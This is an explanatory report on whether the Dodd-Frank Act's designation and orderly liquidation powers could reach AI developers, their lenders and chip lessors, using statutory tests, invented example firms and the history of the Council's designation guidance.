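# Dodd-Frank designation and orderly liquidation as models for handling AI developers

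## What the two Dodd-Frank powers do, and why they are proposed for AI developers

Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Wall Street Reform and Consumer Protection Act in 2010 in response to the financial crisis of 2007–2008. The act gave the US government two powers over large financial firms that are not banks. Title I lets regulators put such a firm under the supervision of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Title II lets the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), the agency that insures bank deposits and closes failed banks, wind up such a firm outside the bankruptcy courts when it fails.

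In the last two years, some politicians, campaigners and scholars have asked whether the government needs similar powers over AI developers, companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic that build large general-purpose models. These companies have committed very large sums to data centers and chips, and a growing number of firms lend to them, build for them or rely on their models.

### Lehman, AIG and the missing third choice

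Lehman Brothers, then the fourth-largest investment bank in the United States, filed for ordinary bankruptcy on September 15, 2008. A bankruptcy court divides what is left of a company among its creditors, and the judge has no duty to keep financial markets working in the meantime. Lehman's trading partners cancelled their contracts with it. A money market fund that held Lehman's debt could no longer repay its investors in full, and investors in similar funds rushed to withdraw their money.

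One day after the filing, the Federal Reserve agreed to lend up to $85 billion to American International Group (AIG), an insurer that had sold banks protection against losses on mortgage securities. In return, the government took a stake of nearly 80 percent in the company. The loan kept AIG in business and spared its trading partners their losses, but officials had arranged it in days, with public money and no procedure written for the purpose.

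Before Dodd-Frank, regulators already had a procedure for failing banks. *Too Scared to Use* (Zhang, 2026), a law review article on the Dodd-Frank regime, describes how the FDIC typically takes over a failing bank on a Friday evening and reopens its operations on Monday morning. More than 3,500 US banks have failed since 1933. The procedure did not cover investment banks or insurance groups, which also faced looser federal safety rules than banks did. Congress wrote Title II to provide a way to handle such firms when they fail, and Title I to fill the gap in their supervision before that point.

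### What each power does

Title I created the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC, or "the Council"). The Congressional Research Service report *Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2025) lists ten voting members: the Treasury Secretary (the chair), the heads of eight federal financial regulators, and an independent insurance expert. Another five members, including state regulators, have no vote. The Council monitors threats to financial stability and makes recommendations, most of them nonbinding, but is not itself a regulator.

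Section 113 of the Act gives the Council its strongest power, designation, which puts a nonbank financial company under Federal Reserve supervision. Such a company works predominantly in finance, meaning that at least 85 percent of its revenue or assets are tied to financial activities, and is not a bank holding company (a company that controls a bank). The Council may designate a company if its "material financial distress", meaning imminent danger of insolvency or default, could threaten US financial stability. It may also do so if the size, mix or interconnectedness of the company's activities could pose that threat. Designation takes a two-thirds vote that includes the Treasury Secretary, so the Secretary has a veto.

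After the vote, the Federal Reserve sets enhanced prudential standards for the firm, which are stricter rules on capital, liquidity and risk management than the firm would otherwise face. The firm must also write a resolution plan, or "living will", explaining how it could go through bankruptcy quickly without wider damage.

Title II applies when a firm is failing. Bankruptcy remains the normal route, and the government may use Title II only where bankruptcy would harm financial stability. The FDIC then becomes receiver, taking control of the company and its assets, and carries out an orderly liquidation. It can move the parts worth keeping into a bridge company, a temporary firm that it runs until it finds a buyer or another solution. It can also borrow from the Treasury through the Orderly Liquidation Fund. Shareholders and creditors are meant to bear the losses, and the government must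 recover what it lends from the firm's assets or, if those fall short, from other large financial firms.

Each power can be used without the other. A designated firm that failed would go to bankruptcy court by default, and its living will must assume this. The FDIC can also liquidate a financial company that the Council never designated, so officials could decline to designate a firm for years and still use Title II in the week it collapsed, provided the firm met the Act's definition of a financial company.

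### The record of use

The Council has designated four nonbank firms, all between July 2013 and December 2014. The dates below come from the Congressional Research Service.

| Firm | Business | Designated | Released |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIG | Insurance | July 2013 | September 2017, by the Council |
| GE Capital | Lending | July 2013 | June 2016, by the Council |
| Prudential Financial | Insurance | September 2013 | October 2018, by the Council |
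| MetLife | Insurance | December 2014 | March 2016, by a federal court |

GE Capital earned its release as the law's drafters might have hoped, by selling $272 billion of assets and cutting its short-term funding by 86 percent. Prudential's case is harder to follow, since its total assets grew between the two votes and the Council blacked out much of its published reasoning. MetLife sued to overturn its designation and won.

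No firm has been under designation since October 2018. In *Audit of the Financial Stability Oversight Council’s Designation of Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026), CIGFO, a body of federal inspectors general, found that the Council selected no company for designation from December 2019 to July 2024. The Council's committee on designation never met in that time, although its charter called for quarterly meetings. Nothing suggests that this has changed since. In March 2026 the Council proposed guidance that would make designation harder, and it was still working on the final text in July, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meeting on July 15, 2026* (2026). The Treasury's account of the September meeting, *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026), mentions no designation.

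The Congressional Research Service offers three possible explanations for why the power fell out of use: that no dangerous nonbank firms remain, that Council members doubt designation reduces risk, or that designation proved politically untenable. It discusses the last at greatest length. Because the Council had designated only four firms, they could credibly complain of being singled out, and three of them were insurers, whose regulation Congress had left to the states. The first explanation looks the weakest, because the largest nonbank firms have mostly grown since 2018.

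No Treasury Secretary has ever appointed the FDIC as receiver under Title II, and Zhang was still describing the regime as untested in mid-2026. The nearest occasion for using it came in March 2023, when depositors ran on Silicon Valley Bank. The bank had filed a living will the year before, but regulators set it aside, guaranteed the uninsured deposits at the banks that failed and offered emergency support to the whole banking sector. Zhang argues that officials in a panic prefer methods that have worked before, because getting a first attempt wrong could do so much damage. If he is right, an AI developer would be a poor candidate for the first use of Title II, since the FDIC knows far less about such a company than about a bank.

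### How AI developers came into the discussion

The comparison with 2008 predates the current worry about AI debt. *We may face another 'too big to fail' scenario* (2024), a law professor's opinion piece in West Hawaii Today, warned that the public might again have to rescue the risk takers if a leading AI company ran into financial trouble. It looked to Dodd-Frank for lessons. The idea drew little notice until OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, raised the subject itself.

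On November 5, 2025, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, spoke at a *Wall Street Journal* conference about how to pay for the company's data center expansion, which was expected to cost more than $1 trillion. Lenders did not know how long the equipment would keep its value. Friar suggested that the government might "backstop the guarantee that allows the financing to happen" (Tangermann, *Trump Admin Says It’s Not Bailing Out the AI Industry*). She said federal loan guarantees would "really drop the cost of the financing" (AFP, *After criticism, OpenAI retracts government guarantee idea*, 2025).

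She withdrew the suggestion that same night. She wrote on LinkedIn that OpenAI was not seeking a government backstop for its infrastructure commitments and that the word "backstop" had "muddied the point", according to Quartz's *OpenAI walks back remarks about government support for its AI spending spree*. On Thursday the chief executive, Sam Altman, denied that the company wanted a bailout. David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, wrote that there would be "no federal bailout for AI", and that the country had at least five major companies at the frontier: "If one fails, others will take its place." By Friday unnamed officials had told reporters that the administration had no plans for a backstop, according to Bloomberg's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025).

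The retreat did not convince everyone, partly because OpenAI had already made written requests for government help. Senator Elizabeth Warren listed them in a letter of November 18, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025). OpenAI had asked the White House to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centers, and to provide grants or loan guarantees under the Defense Production Act, a law for building up industries that matter to national security. Warren suspected that OpenAI was deliberately tying itself so closely to the government and the economy that officials would have no choice but to step in.

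In *How To Grow Too Big To Fail*, an essay on the episode, Leicht makes a less sinister version of the same point. He doubts OpenAI was planning for a bailout, but he thinks it benefits from seeming likely to get one, because investors and foreign governments are more willing to make deals with a company they expect the US government to protect. He also doubts the government would rescue it. Governments have saved large firms to protect jobs, as with the carmakers in 2008–2009, or for their strategic value, as with Lockheed in 1971. OpenAI employs few people, and a crash would itself weaken the case that AI is strategically vital. Much of the investment is still planned rather than built, and other companies could take over the data centers that do exist.

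However, the journalist Shakeel Hashim, cited in Semafor's *Why OpenAI won't need a government bailout*, wrote that a backstop "is not as insane as it sounds" if one accepts that the race with China is existential.

The loan guarantee Friar described is close to the opposite of an orderly liquidation. A guarantee protects lenders from loss and keeps the borrower going, while Title II closes the company and makes its shareholders and creditors bear the losses. One of the Council's purposes under the Act is to end the expectation that the government will shield investors in large firms from losses, and Leicht describes much the same expectation forming around OpenAI. Dodd-Frank appeals to people who oppose bailouts because it gives officials an alternative when a large company fails.

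In a letter dated November 20, 2025, House members asked the Council to study how a rapid fall in the value of AI assets would affect the financial system (Office of Rep. Foster, 2025). A Senate bill of June 2026, the AI Bubble Transparency Act, would require the Council to report publicly on financial firms' exposure to AI companies, according to a summary from the Senate Banking Committee (2026). Neither proposal would let the Council designate an AI developer.

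*The Won't Get Fooled Again Act*, from the advocacy group New Consensus, would go much further. It would create a category of "Systemically Important Technology Institutions" for major AI and computing providers, and would turn any that failed into public utilities at the industry's expense.

The argument over public money has since widened. Ma (2026) reported in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’* that by June 2026 Sacks had left his post, Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed 50 percent government ownership of AI companies, and Trump was talking about a federal "partnership" with them. In November 2026 the Revolving Door Project again urged Democrats to rule out public funds for the industry under any circumstances (*RDP Calls for Closing the Door to Any Possibility of AI Bailout*, 2026).

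### Three questions that often run together

People who call an AI developer "too big to fail" may be making a claim about the economy, making a claim about the law or proposing a policy, and each needs a separate answer.

Whether a developer's failure would endanger the financial system depends on who has lent to the company, who holds its shares and who relies on its service. Sacks's reply addresses only the last group. If one developer closes, its customers may well move to a rival, but the rival will not repay the failed company's lenders. Leicht also doubts that the rivals would be unharmed, because the same deals and optimism support them all.

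Even if the danger is real, the Dodd-Frank tools might not help. Zhang argues that Title II suits the failure of a single firm and does little in a general panic, when support has to cover the whole system. A collapse in AI valuations could easily cause a general panic. As for Title I, Travis Hill, the FDIC's chairman, doubts that requirements designed for large banks suit the varied businesses of nonbank firms, according to American Banker's *FSOC guidance sets 'very high' bar for nonbank designation*. He was speaking of financial companies, and AI developers are even less like banks.

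Whether Dodd-Frank covers an AI developer depends on the company's business. The Council may study risks that arise outside the financial industry, which is why House members could ask it about AI valuations, but it may designate only nonbank financial companies. The federal government judged the carmakers' failure too damaging to allow, yet Dodd-Frank would not have made a carmaker eligible for designation, however many jobs depended on it, because making cars is not a financial activity. An official considering an AI developer would therefore first need to check whether the law covers it.

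## Testing whether an AI developer counts as a financial company

An official calculates whether at least 85 percent of a company's revenue comes from finance. Deciding which revenue counts as financial is harder, because Congress defined financial activities through a list in an older banking law. A company that sells general-purpose AI models falls far short on revenue. Companies that own the developer's chips, lend it money or process payments for its users may qualify as financial companies. A young developer that has raised a great deal of money and not yet spent it may also qualify.

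### Two definitions

The 85 percent test for designation is in section 102 of the Dodd-Frank Act. Under the text in the U.S. Code's *Title 12—Banks and Banking*, a company meets the test if activities that are "financial in nature" account for at least 85 percent of either its gross revenue or its assets, counting all its subsidiaries. Congress excluded bank holding companies, as well as registered securities exchanges, clearing agencies and a few similar bodies.

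The Federal Reserve turned this into a working test in Regulation PP. The current text is in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, as *Definitions Relating to Title I of the Dodd-Frank Act (Regulation PP)* (2013). A company counts as financial if it reached 85 percent in either of its last two completed fiscal years, so it does not drop out because of one unusual year. The Council may also use newer information, for instance after a merger, but the threshold is still 85 percent.

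While the Federal Reserve Board was drafting the rule, several commenters asked for a lower percentage. The Board replied in its notice explaining the final rule, *Definitions of "Predominantly Engaged In Financial Activities" and "Significant" Nonbank Financial Company* (2013), that it had no discretion to lower a threshold set by Congress. Regulators therefore could not lower the threshold to cover an AI developer.

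For orderly liquidation, the definition is in section 201 of the Act, reproduced in the U.S. Code's *Orderly Liquidation Authority*. It has an 85 percent revenue test but no asset test, and it counts activities "incidental" to finance as well as financial ones. The FDIC lists these activities in a rule, eCFR's *Predominantly engaged in activities that are financial or incidental thereto*. The company must also be organized under US federal or state law. A foreign AI developer's parent company therefore could not go through Title II, although Title I does extend to foreign companies. If a company's board objects to the FDIC's appointment as receiver, a court briefly reviews whether the company fits the definition.

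Any company that the Council has designated automatically counts as a financial company under Title II, whatever its revenue. Officials would have to designate a company that qualifies on assets alone before they could liquidate it.

### What section 4(k) covers

Both definitions depend on section 4(k) of the Bank Holding Company Act of 1956. Congress added the section in 1999, through the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, to list the businesses that bank owners could enter. Dodd-Frank uses the same list to decide whether a company that owns no bank is in finance.

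The core of the list is lending, insuring, dealing in securities, investing other people's money and giving financial advice. Congress also included everything that the Federal Reserve had earlier found to be closely related to banking, or usual in banking abroad. As a result, the list extends to couriers who carry checks between banks, travel agencies that operate alongside a financial service, and companies that sell postage stamps along with banking services.

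Companies that own banks must meet conditions when they engage in financial activities. Some commenters worried that if the definition included those conditions, a company could avoid designation by breaking one. The Federal Reserve dropped the conditions that exist only to keep banks safe. It kept those that separate finance from ordinary commerce, partly because other commenters feared that the definition would otherwise cover manufacturers and retailers.

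The test depends on a company's activities, not on what type of company it is. The Federal Reserve Board made this point to energy and commodity firms that wanted it to ignore their derivatives trading. An AI developer therefore could not avoid the test by calling itself a technology company, but training a general-purpose model and selling access to it are not on the list of financial activities.

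Some of an AI developer's revenue might count as financial. Tax preparation, investment advice and economic forecasting are all financial activities. So is management consulting, and the foreign-banking part of the list of financial activities includes advice to any client on nonfinancial matters, provided the consultant does not gain control of the client. Under that wording, a developer that charges companies for advice on reorganizing their work around its models could be earning financial revenue. Consumer subscriptions are harder to classify. A single monthly fee may cover a subscriber's questions about both a tax return and dinner, and Regulation PP has no formula for dividing that fee.

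The list can also grow, because section 4(k) lets the Federal Reserve, in consultation with the Treasury Secretary, find that more activities are financial in nature. One commenter wanted to freeze the list as it stood when Dodd-Frank passed. The Federal Reserve refused, so any addition would count toward the 85 percent threshold as soon as it took effect.

In theory, regulators could cover AI developers without going back to Congress by adding the supply of general-purpose AI to the list of financial activities. However, they would have to find that it is a financial activity, which would be difficult to defend when most customers use the AI for something else. The finding would also let qualifying bank owners go into the AI business, because the same list still determines which businesses they may enter.

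### Developer X's revenue

Developer X, an invented company, sells general-purpose AI models to businesses and consumers. It has annual revenue of $60 billion and assets of $200 billion. Of that revenue, $3 billion might count as coming from processing financial data for banks, which would make its financial share 3 ÷ 60, or 5 percent.

Suppose that its other revenue stays at $57 billion and its financial revenue, F, grows until the company passes:

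F ÷ (F + 57) = 0.85, so F = 57 × 0.85 ÷ 0.15 = 323

To count as a financial company, Developer X would need $323 billion of financial revenue, more than a hundred times what it has, which would bring its total revenue to $380 billion. Alternatively, it could keep its $3 billion of financial revenue and cut its other revenue to about $0.5 billion. In general, a company needs about $5.67 of financial revenue for every dollar it earns elsewhere.

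The $3 billion depends on how officials read one item on the list, data processing. Under Regulation PP, this covers processing, storing and transmitting "financial, banking or economic" data, and supplying software, databases and advice for those tasks. Running a bank's loan applications through Developer X's model fits fairly well. If the same bank uses the model to write software or answer questions about staff holidays, the data are not financial, even though the customer is a bank. "Economic" is looser, and an ambitious official might read it to include a retailer's sales forecasts. Even if half of Developer X's revenue counted as data processing on such readings, the company would still be 35 percentage points short of the threshold.

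A lawyer seeking to have Developer X treated as a financial company might cite Regulation Y, the Federal Reserve's rules for bank holding companies. Item (b)(14) in eCFR's *List of permissible nonbanking activities* lets a bank holding company's data-processing business earn up to 49 percent of its data-processing revenue from nonfinancial data. The Federal Reserve Board's *Bank Holding Companies and Change in Bank Control* (2003) raised that limit from 30 percent. The lawyer could argue that if a bank holding company may process nonfinancial data as part of a financial business, the same work should count as financial for Developer X.

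The argument is weak because neither Regulation PP nor the FDIC's rule repeats the 49 percent allowance. Both rules include an allowance for general-purpose hardware that a company supplies with financial data processing, up to 30 percent of which counts as financial, so the drafters could have included the 49 percent allowance too. The Federal Reserve Board also explained in 2013 that only the financial portion of a company's data processing counts, along with the permitted hardware.

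Even if the argument succeeded, Developer X's financial share would rise only to about 10 percent. With a 49 percent limit, $3 billion of financial processing would allow at most another $2.9 billion of nonfinancial work to count as financial.

Under Title II the figure is the same 5 percent, unless the company has revenue from incidental activities. The FDIC's main example of an incidental activity is acting as a "finder", which means bringing together buyers and sellers who then make their own deals. An online marketplace can qualify. So might an AI shopping assistant that only introduces customers to shops, but not one that negotiates a particular purchase or commits the customer to it. A company that stores or delivers the goods is not a finder either. AI agents that complete purchases for their users therefore fall outside the category, although a fee for handling the payment could count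 separately.

### Developer X's assets

The 5 percent is a share of revenue only. Developer X's share of financial assets depends on what makes up its $200 billion, and Regulation PP has some unexpected rules about this.

The calculation excludes cash and goodwill (the premium a company pays over the fair value of what it acquires). Cash equivalents, such as short-term Treasury bills, count as financial assets. Money that customers owe the company is presumed to be a loan, and a stake in another company whose accounts it does not combine with its own is presumed to be a financial investment. The company can rebut either presumption by giving the Council evidence.

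If Developer X held no cash or goodwill, $170 billion of its assets would have to be financial, leaving $30 billion for its chips, data centers and everything else. A company that has spent heavily on computing equipment is unlikely to meet that threshold. Developer X could also easily rebut the presumptions. The Federal Reserve Board said the presumption may be wrong for stakes in suppliers and for joint ventures related to a company's main business, and a share in a chipmaker or a data center venture would resemble these. Ordinary customer bills with a due date and no interest are not loans.

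But a developer that has just raised money can pass the Title I test even if it does nothing but AI research. Another invented company has $10 billion of assets: $1 billion of cash in the bank, $8 billion in Treasury bills and $1 billion of computers. Without the cash, it has $9 billion of assets, of which 89 percent are financial, so it passes.

The Federal Reserve knew that the rule could cover a company's spare funds. Commenters asked it to exclude government securities and similar holdings, but it declined because it considered such investments intrinsic to commercial banking. It also counted financial activities that a company carries out only for itself. If the young developer had no sales, interest might be its only income, and the developer could conceivably meet the Title II revenue test as well, depending on how its accounts classify the interest.

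Passing the test only makes a company eligible for designation. A company that keeps most of its money in Treasury bills is in little danger of default, so the Council would have no obvious reason to designate it while the money stayed there. But because a company can pass on the basis of either of its last two fiscal years, it would stay eligible for two years after the year-end at which it passed. By then it might have spent the money on chips and borrowed more. A lawyer trying to designate a real developer should therefore check its recent balance sheets as well as its revenue.

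### Companies that own the chips or lend the money

A separate company can buy the chips or build the data center that an AI developer uses, and lease them to the developer. Leasing is on the section 4(k) list, so the owner may be a financial company even though the developer, its only tenant, is not.

The lease has to resemble a loan. Regulation PP requires it to have an initial term of at least 90 days and to be "nonoperating", which means that the owner does not directly or indirectly operate, service, maintain or repair the property during the term. A company that buys chips and leases them for five years to a developer that installs and runs them would probably meet both conditions. A cloud company that runs its own chips and rents them out by the hour would meet neither.

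Leases of buildings must meet further conditions. Suppose a data center costs $4 billion, and financing it over the lease costs another $1.2 billion. When the lease begins, the owner must expect to recover $5.2 billion from rent, tax benefits and the building's value when the lease ends. The owner may assume a final value of no more than 25 percent of the purchase cost, here $1 billion, so at least $4.2 billion has to come from rent and tax benefits. A landlord is in the property business if it expects the building to keep most of its value and plans to lease it again, or if it runs the cooling and power supply for the tenants.

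Lending is simpler because making loans counts as financial without any of these conditions. A company or fund whose business is lending to AI developers passes both tests, whatever it takes as collateral. Funds that buy companies to sell them later also count, provided they do not routinely manage those companies. An investment fund could therefore be a financial company because of its stake in a data center operator, even if the operator is not one.

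A small AI supplier that earns 90 percent of its revenue from reading loan files and checking transactions for banks could also be a financial company under both titles, through the data-processing item. The developer of the model it uses would still not qualify. The definition depends on the share of a company's business that is in finance, which has little to do with how many banks would be in trouble if the company closed.

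### Reaching a finance arm without its parent

An AI group's leasing, lending or payment business usually earns too little revenue to change the whole group's result. Transferring money is a financial activity, and so is providing any "device or other instrumentality" for transferring it. Suppose Developer X's assistant handled $100 billion of purchases a year for a 2 percent fee, and its accounts recorded only the fee as revenue. The company would gain $2 billion of financial revenue, raising the financial share of its total from 5 percent to 8 percent.

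However, officials can test a company's finance business on its own. The Council designated GE Capital without its parent, General Electric, which made jet engines, turbines and medical scanners. Section 102 allows this because its test combines a company with its subsidiaries but not with its owner. General Electric's industrial sales therefore did not reduce the share of GE Capital's business that counted as financial.

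Title II appears to allow the same approach. Section 201's clause on subsidiaries covers only subsidiaries of financial companies, so a developer's finance arm would have to qualify under the broader clause on "any company" that works predominantly in finance. On its face, that wording includes a company with a nonfinancial parent.

A separate payment company within an AI group would therefore probably pass both tests, apart from any rules for payment systems and bank suppliers. So would a subsidiary that leased chips on the right terms, or one that lent customers money to buy AI services.

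This would be less useful than it was with General Electric. GE Capital lent to many customers outside the group, so supervising it meant supervising most of the risk it took. A subsidiary that leases chips to its parent, the developer, has one important customer. If the developer stopped paying rent, the subsidiary would fail with it, and the Federal Reserve would have been supervising the subsidiary while the danger built up at the developer. The FDIC could then liquidate the subsidiary under Title II, but the developer would go to bankruptcy court, and both proceedings would deal with the same chips.

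### The anti-evasion clause

Congress expected some companies to rearrange themselves to stay below 85 percent. Section 113(c) of the Act allows the Council to act against any kind of company that organizes or operates itself to evade Title I. According to the Federal Reserve Board, the Council must also find that the company's financial activities, or distress related to them, would threaten US financial stability. The Council needs the same majority as for an ordinary designation, according to its rule as reproduced on LegalFix.

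A lender to AI developers with $17 billion of financial revenue and $3 billion of other revenue would get exactly 85 percent of its revenue from financial activities, enough to count as a nonbank financial company. If it bought a data center operator with $1 billion in sales, that share would fall to 81 percent, and after two fiscal years at that level it would no longer qualify. The Council could use section 113(c) if it could show that the lender made the purchase to avoid designation. A chip-leasing company would raise the same suspicion if it took on a nominal maintenance contract so that its leases no longer counted as nonoperating.

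Developer X, by contrast, has nothing to evade, because it has always been an AI company and would have fallen outside Title I however it was organized. Even if the Council found evasion, it could place only the company's financial activities under supervision, which here means the $3 billion of data processing for banks. Model training, the data centers and the other $57 billion of sales would not be supervised.

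The Council also could not use section 113(c) to reach the developer's own reserves, including the Treasury bills that can push a young developer over the 85 percent threshold. Its rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2012) excludes a company's internal treasury, investment and employee-benefit work from "financial activities" for this purpose.

### Which AI-related companies pass

The table shows how the tests apply to typical cases. "Likely" means the company passes if at least 85 percent of its revenue comes from the business described.

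| Kind of company | Title I: designation | Title II: liquidation | What decides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose developer such as Developer X | No on revenue; very unlikely on assets | No | 5 percent of revenue is financial |
| Newly funded developer holding mostly Treasury bills | Possible, on assets | Unlikely once it has sales, unless first designated | Cash equivalents count as financial assets |
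| AI supplier that processes financial data for banks | Likely | Likely | The type of data, not the type of customer |
| Company that leases out chips and leaves the tenant to run them | Likely | Likely | Nonoperating lease of at least 90 days |
| Data center landlord that runs the building | No | No | Operating the property makes it a rental business |
| Cloud company that rents out computing by the hour | No | No | It runs the equipment, and the terms are too short |
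| Fund or company that lends to AI developers | Yes | Yes | Lending always counts |
| Payment subsidiary of an AI group | Likely | Likely | Officials can test it apart from its parent |
| AI marketplace that only introduces buyers to sellers | No | Likely | "Finder" services count only under Title II |

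## How the Council designates a firm

A company that passes the 85 percent test becomes eligible for designation, but the Council still has to find that it could endanger the financial system. For example, Lender Y, another invented company, has $100 billion of loans to AI developers and data center owners. It funded them with $10 billion from shareholders and $90 billion of debt, $30 billion of which it must repay within a year.

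Section 113 of the Dodd-Frank Act sets the standard for designation and gives the company rights in the process. The Council has added its own guidance on when and how it will use its power to designate. It has rewritten that guidance twice since 2012 and proposed another rewrite in March 2026. Each version changes how hard it would be to designate Lender Y.

### What the Council has to find

Section 113, reproduced in the U.S. Code's *Council authority*, lets the Council designate a company on either of two grounds. For the first, material financial distress, officials assume Lender Y is close to default and work out who else would be harmed. The second, the company's activities, can apply even while the company is healthy. Lender Y might meet it if it supplied so much of the money for data centers that credit markets would be disrupted if it stopped lending. Congress required only that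 the distress or the activities "could" threaten financial stability, so the Council does not have to show that the harm is probable.

The Council must consider ten listed factors and may add any other that bears on risk. Several cover how much the company has borrowed, its off-balance-sheet obligations, and how much it relies on short-term funding. Others cover its dealings with large banks and other financial companies, its importance as a source of credit (with a separate factor for low-income and minority communities), and its financial assets, including whether it owns them or manages them for others. The Council must also consider the scale and mix of the company's activities and the extent to which financial regulators already supervise it.

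Lender Y would look risky on several of these factors. It has ten dollars of loans for every dollar of its shareholders' money, so if the loans lost more than 10 percent of their value, it would owe more than it owned. It also has to replace $30 billion of funding within a year, and investors might refuse to provide it if they lost confidence in AI companies. Any promises to finance data centers still under construction would count as off-balance-sheet exposures. However, none of the ten factors directly concerns how many businesses use the AI models that the lender's loans helped to build.

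The Council can demand information before it designates a company. Through the Office of Financial Research, a Treasury office that gathers data for it, the Council may require any nonbank financial company or bank holding company to report on itself or on a market in which it takes part. If the reports are not enough to decide whether to designate a company, the Council can ask the Federal Reserve to examine it. The Council could therefore order Lender Y and its competitors to report their AI loans without starting to designate any of them, but it could not use this power on Developer X, which is not a financial company.

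### From the first notice to the courts

The Act does not require the Financial Stability Oversight Council to investigate a company before proposing to designate it. The Council adopted its two-stage review voluntarily, according to its *Guidance on Nonbank Financial Company Determinations* (2023). In Stage 1, staff study the company using public records and information from regulators. The Council notifies the company at least 60 days before voting on whether to proceed to Stage 2, and the company may submit material and meet the staff. In Stage 2, the Council also collects information from the company.

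If the Council then votes to propose a designation, section 113 (full text on Counsel Stack, a legal research site) requires it to explain its reasons to the company in writing. The company has 30 days to request a hearing, which the Council must schedule within 30 days of the request. The final decision is due within 60 days of the hearing, so the company should have one within about four months of the proposal unless it asks for more time. The company may never get to argue its case in person, because the Council can limit the hearing to written material.

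Both the proposed and the final designation require the votes of two-thirds of the members then serving, including the Treasury Secretary. That means seven votes when all ten seats are filled and six when one is vacant.

In an emergency, the same majority can waive or shorten the notice and hearing. The Council must tell the company within 24 hours, and the company then has ten days to ask for a hearing. The Council could use this exception to designate Lender Y during a crisis, but the Federal Reserve would still have to decide afterwards which standards to apply to it.

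The Council must reconsider every designation at least once a year. Releasing a company takes the same vote as designating one, a two-thirds majority that includes the Treasury Secretary, so the Secretary can block either.

A designated company can also sue within 30 days of the final decision, either in the federal district court where it has its home office or in the one in Washington, D.C. The court may consider only whether the decision was "arbitrary and capricious", which roughly means that the Council reasoned badly or ignored something it had to consider. The court must either dismiss the case or order the Council to rescind the designation.

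### Four versions of the guidance

The Council made all four of its designations under its 2012 guidance, which set out three stages of review. The first stage screened every company against the same numerical thresholds, but the Council could also review companies that the screen missed.

In 2019, during the first Trump administration, the Council dropped the thresholds and decided to begin with an activities-based approach, dealing with a risky practice across a whole market, mainly through existing regulators. It would consider designating a single company only if that did not work. It would then assess how likely the company was to fall into distress, and go ahead only if the expected benefits of designation justified the costs.

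The Council removed all three conditions in November 2023, during the Biden administration. On March 25, 2026, it voted unanimously to propose restoring them (Federal Register, 2026). The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell says the proposal would generally reinstate the structure and substance of the 2019 guidance. Debevoise, another law firm, expects the proposal to "lengthen and narrow the path to designation" (*Back to the Future*, 2026).

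| Guidance | What the Council does before designating | What counts as a threat to financial stability | What it would mean for Lender Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Screens companies by numerical thresholds, then reviews them in two more stages | A lower level of harm than in 2019 | Its size and debts could bring it under review without any prior study of AI lending |
| 2019 | Tries an activities-based approach, assesses the likelihood of distress and weighs costs against benefits | "Severe damage" to the broader economy | The Council would turn to it only if regulators could not or did not deal with AI lending |
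| 2023 | Reviews the company in two stages, with none of the three 2019 conditions | Conditions that could "substantially impair" the financial system's ability to support economic activity | The Council could begin with Lender Y itself |
| 2026 proposal | Restores the 2019 conditions, considers economic growth and security, and gives the company a chance to fix the problem | "Severe damage" to the broader economy | Regulators would act first, and Lender Y could then avoid designation by reducing its risks |

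Congress did not define a threat, so the Council's definition matters. Suppose Lender Y's collapse made credit scarce for a year and caused a mild recession. Officials applying the 2023 definition could call that a substantial impairment. Under the 2026 proposal, they would have to argue that it was severe damage. The proposal has no numerical test for severity, and the Council asked the public what measures it should use.

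None of these versions is a binding rule. The Council can depart from its guidance if it acknowledges the change and gives good reasons, but a careless departure is risky, since a court overturned MetLife's designation partly because the Council had not followed its own guidance. Replacing the guidance takes longer because the Council has committed to asking for public comment first. The 2023 version took effect almost nine months after it was proposed.

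### The argument over the bar

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent defended the proposal in the U.S. Treasury's *Financial Stability Oversight Council Issues Proposed Guidance on Nonbank Financial Company Designations*. He wants the Council to look first at practices across markets "rather than single out individual firms". AI lending illustrates the reasoning. If the Council designated Lender Y but not its competitors, Lender Y would have to charge more or lend less, and data center owners would borrow elsewhere. The loans would be just as risky, but less of the lending would be under supervision.

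The Council took the opposite view in 2023. It called the three conditions "inappropriate prerequisites" and argued that waiting for other regulators to act had obstructed a timely response. It still expected to deal with most risks through those regulators, but wanted to be free to use designation first when that suited the problem. The Council now accepts part of this criticism. In its Federal Register notice, it says the main economic cost of the proposal is a possible delay in dealing with a threat that designation would handle better.

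The two sides also disagree about estimating a company's chance of distress. In 2023 the Council warned that such an estimate could cause a run by lenders on a company under review. Lender Y would be vulnerable to a run because so much of its debt comes due within a year. The 2026 proposal partly addresses this concern. The Council would not publicly name a company under review before a final designation, although it would confirm a review that the company had itself announced. It also would not try to show that distress was reasonably likely, and would use the assessment only to judge how much good a designation might do.

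Cost-benefit analysis may be the hardest of the three conditions to satisfy, because its result depends heavily on the estimated chance of failure. The proposal contains no formula, but a simple calculation shows the difficulty. Suppose Lender Y's failure would cost the economy $400 billion, and supervision would halve the chance of failure at a cost of $1 billion a year. If Lender Y has a 2 percent chance of failing in any year, supervision cuts that to 1 percent, a benefit of $4 billion a year. If the chance is 0.2 percent, the benefit is $400 million a year and designation fails the test. The benefit equals the cost when the chance is 0.5 percent. Nobody can estimate the risk of a rare event that precisely, especially for such a new type of lending.

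The Council made much the same point in 2023, when it rejected cost-benefit analysis because crises are too unpredictable. The 2026 proposal would let it use ranges and give weight to effects it cannot quantify. The Council would also assess the company's chance of distress assuming that the financial industry was already under stress and the economy was weak, which should make failure look more likely than in a calm year.

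The Investment Company Institute, the fund managers' trade association, called the proposal "a welcome and much needed step" in *FSOC Moves Toward More Tailored Systemic Risk Framework* (2026). Some fund managers could face designation themselves. Investment management companies or their associations also wrote 11 of the 47 comment letters on the 2023 guidance, and advocacy groups wrote 13.

### AI borrowing under the 2026 proposal

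Under the proposal, officials worried about AI borrowing would first have to examine the market as a whole. They would ask what could set off a crisis, how it would spread, how large the effects would be, and whether it could do "significant damage" to the economy, a lower threshold than the "severe damage" needed to designate a company.

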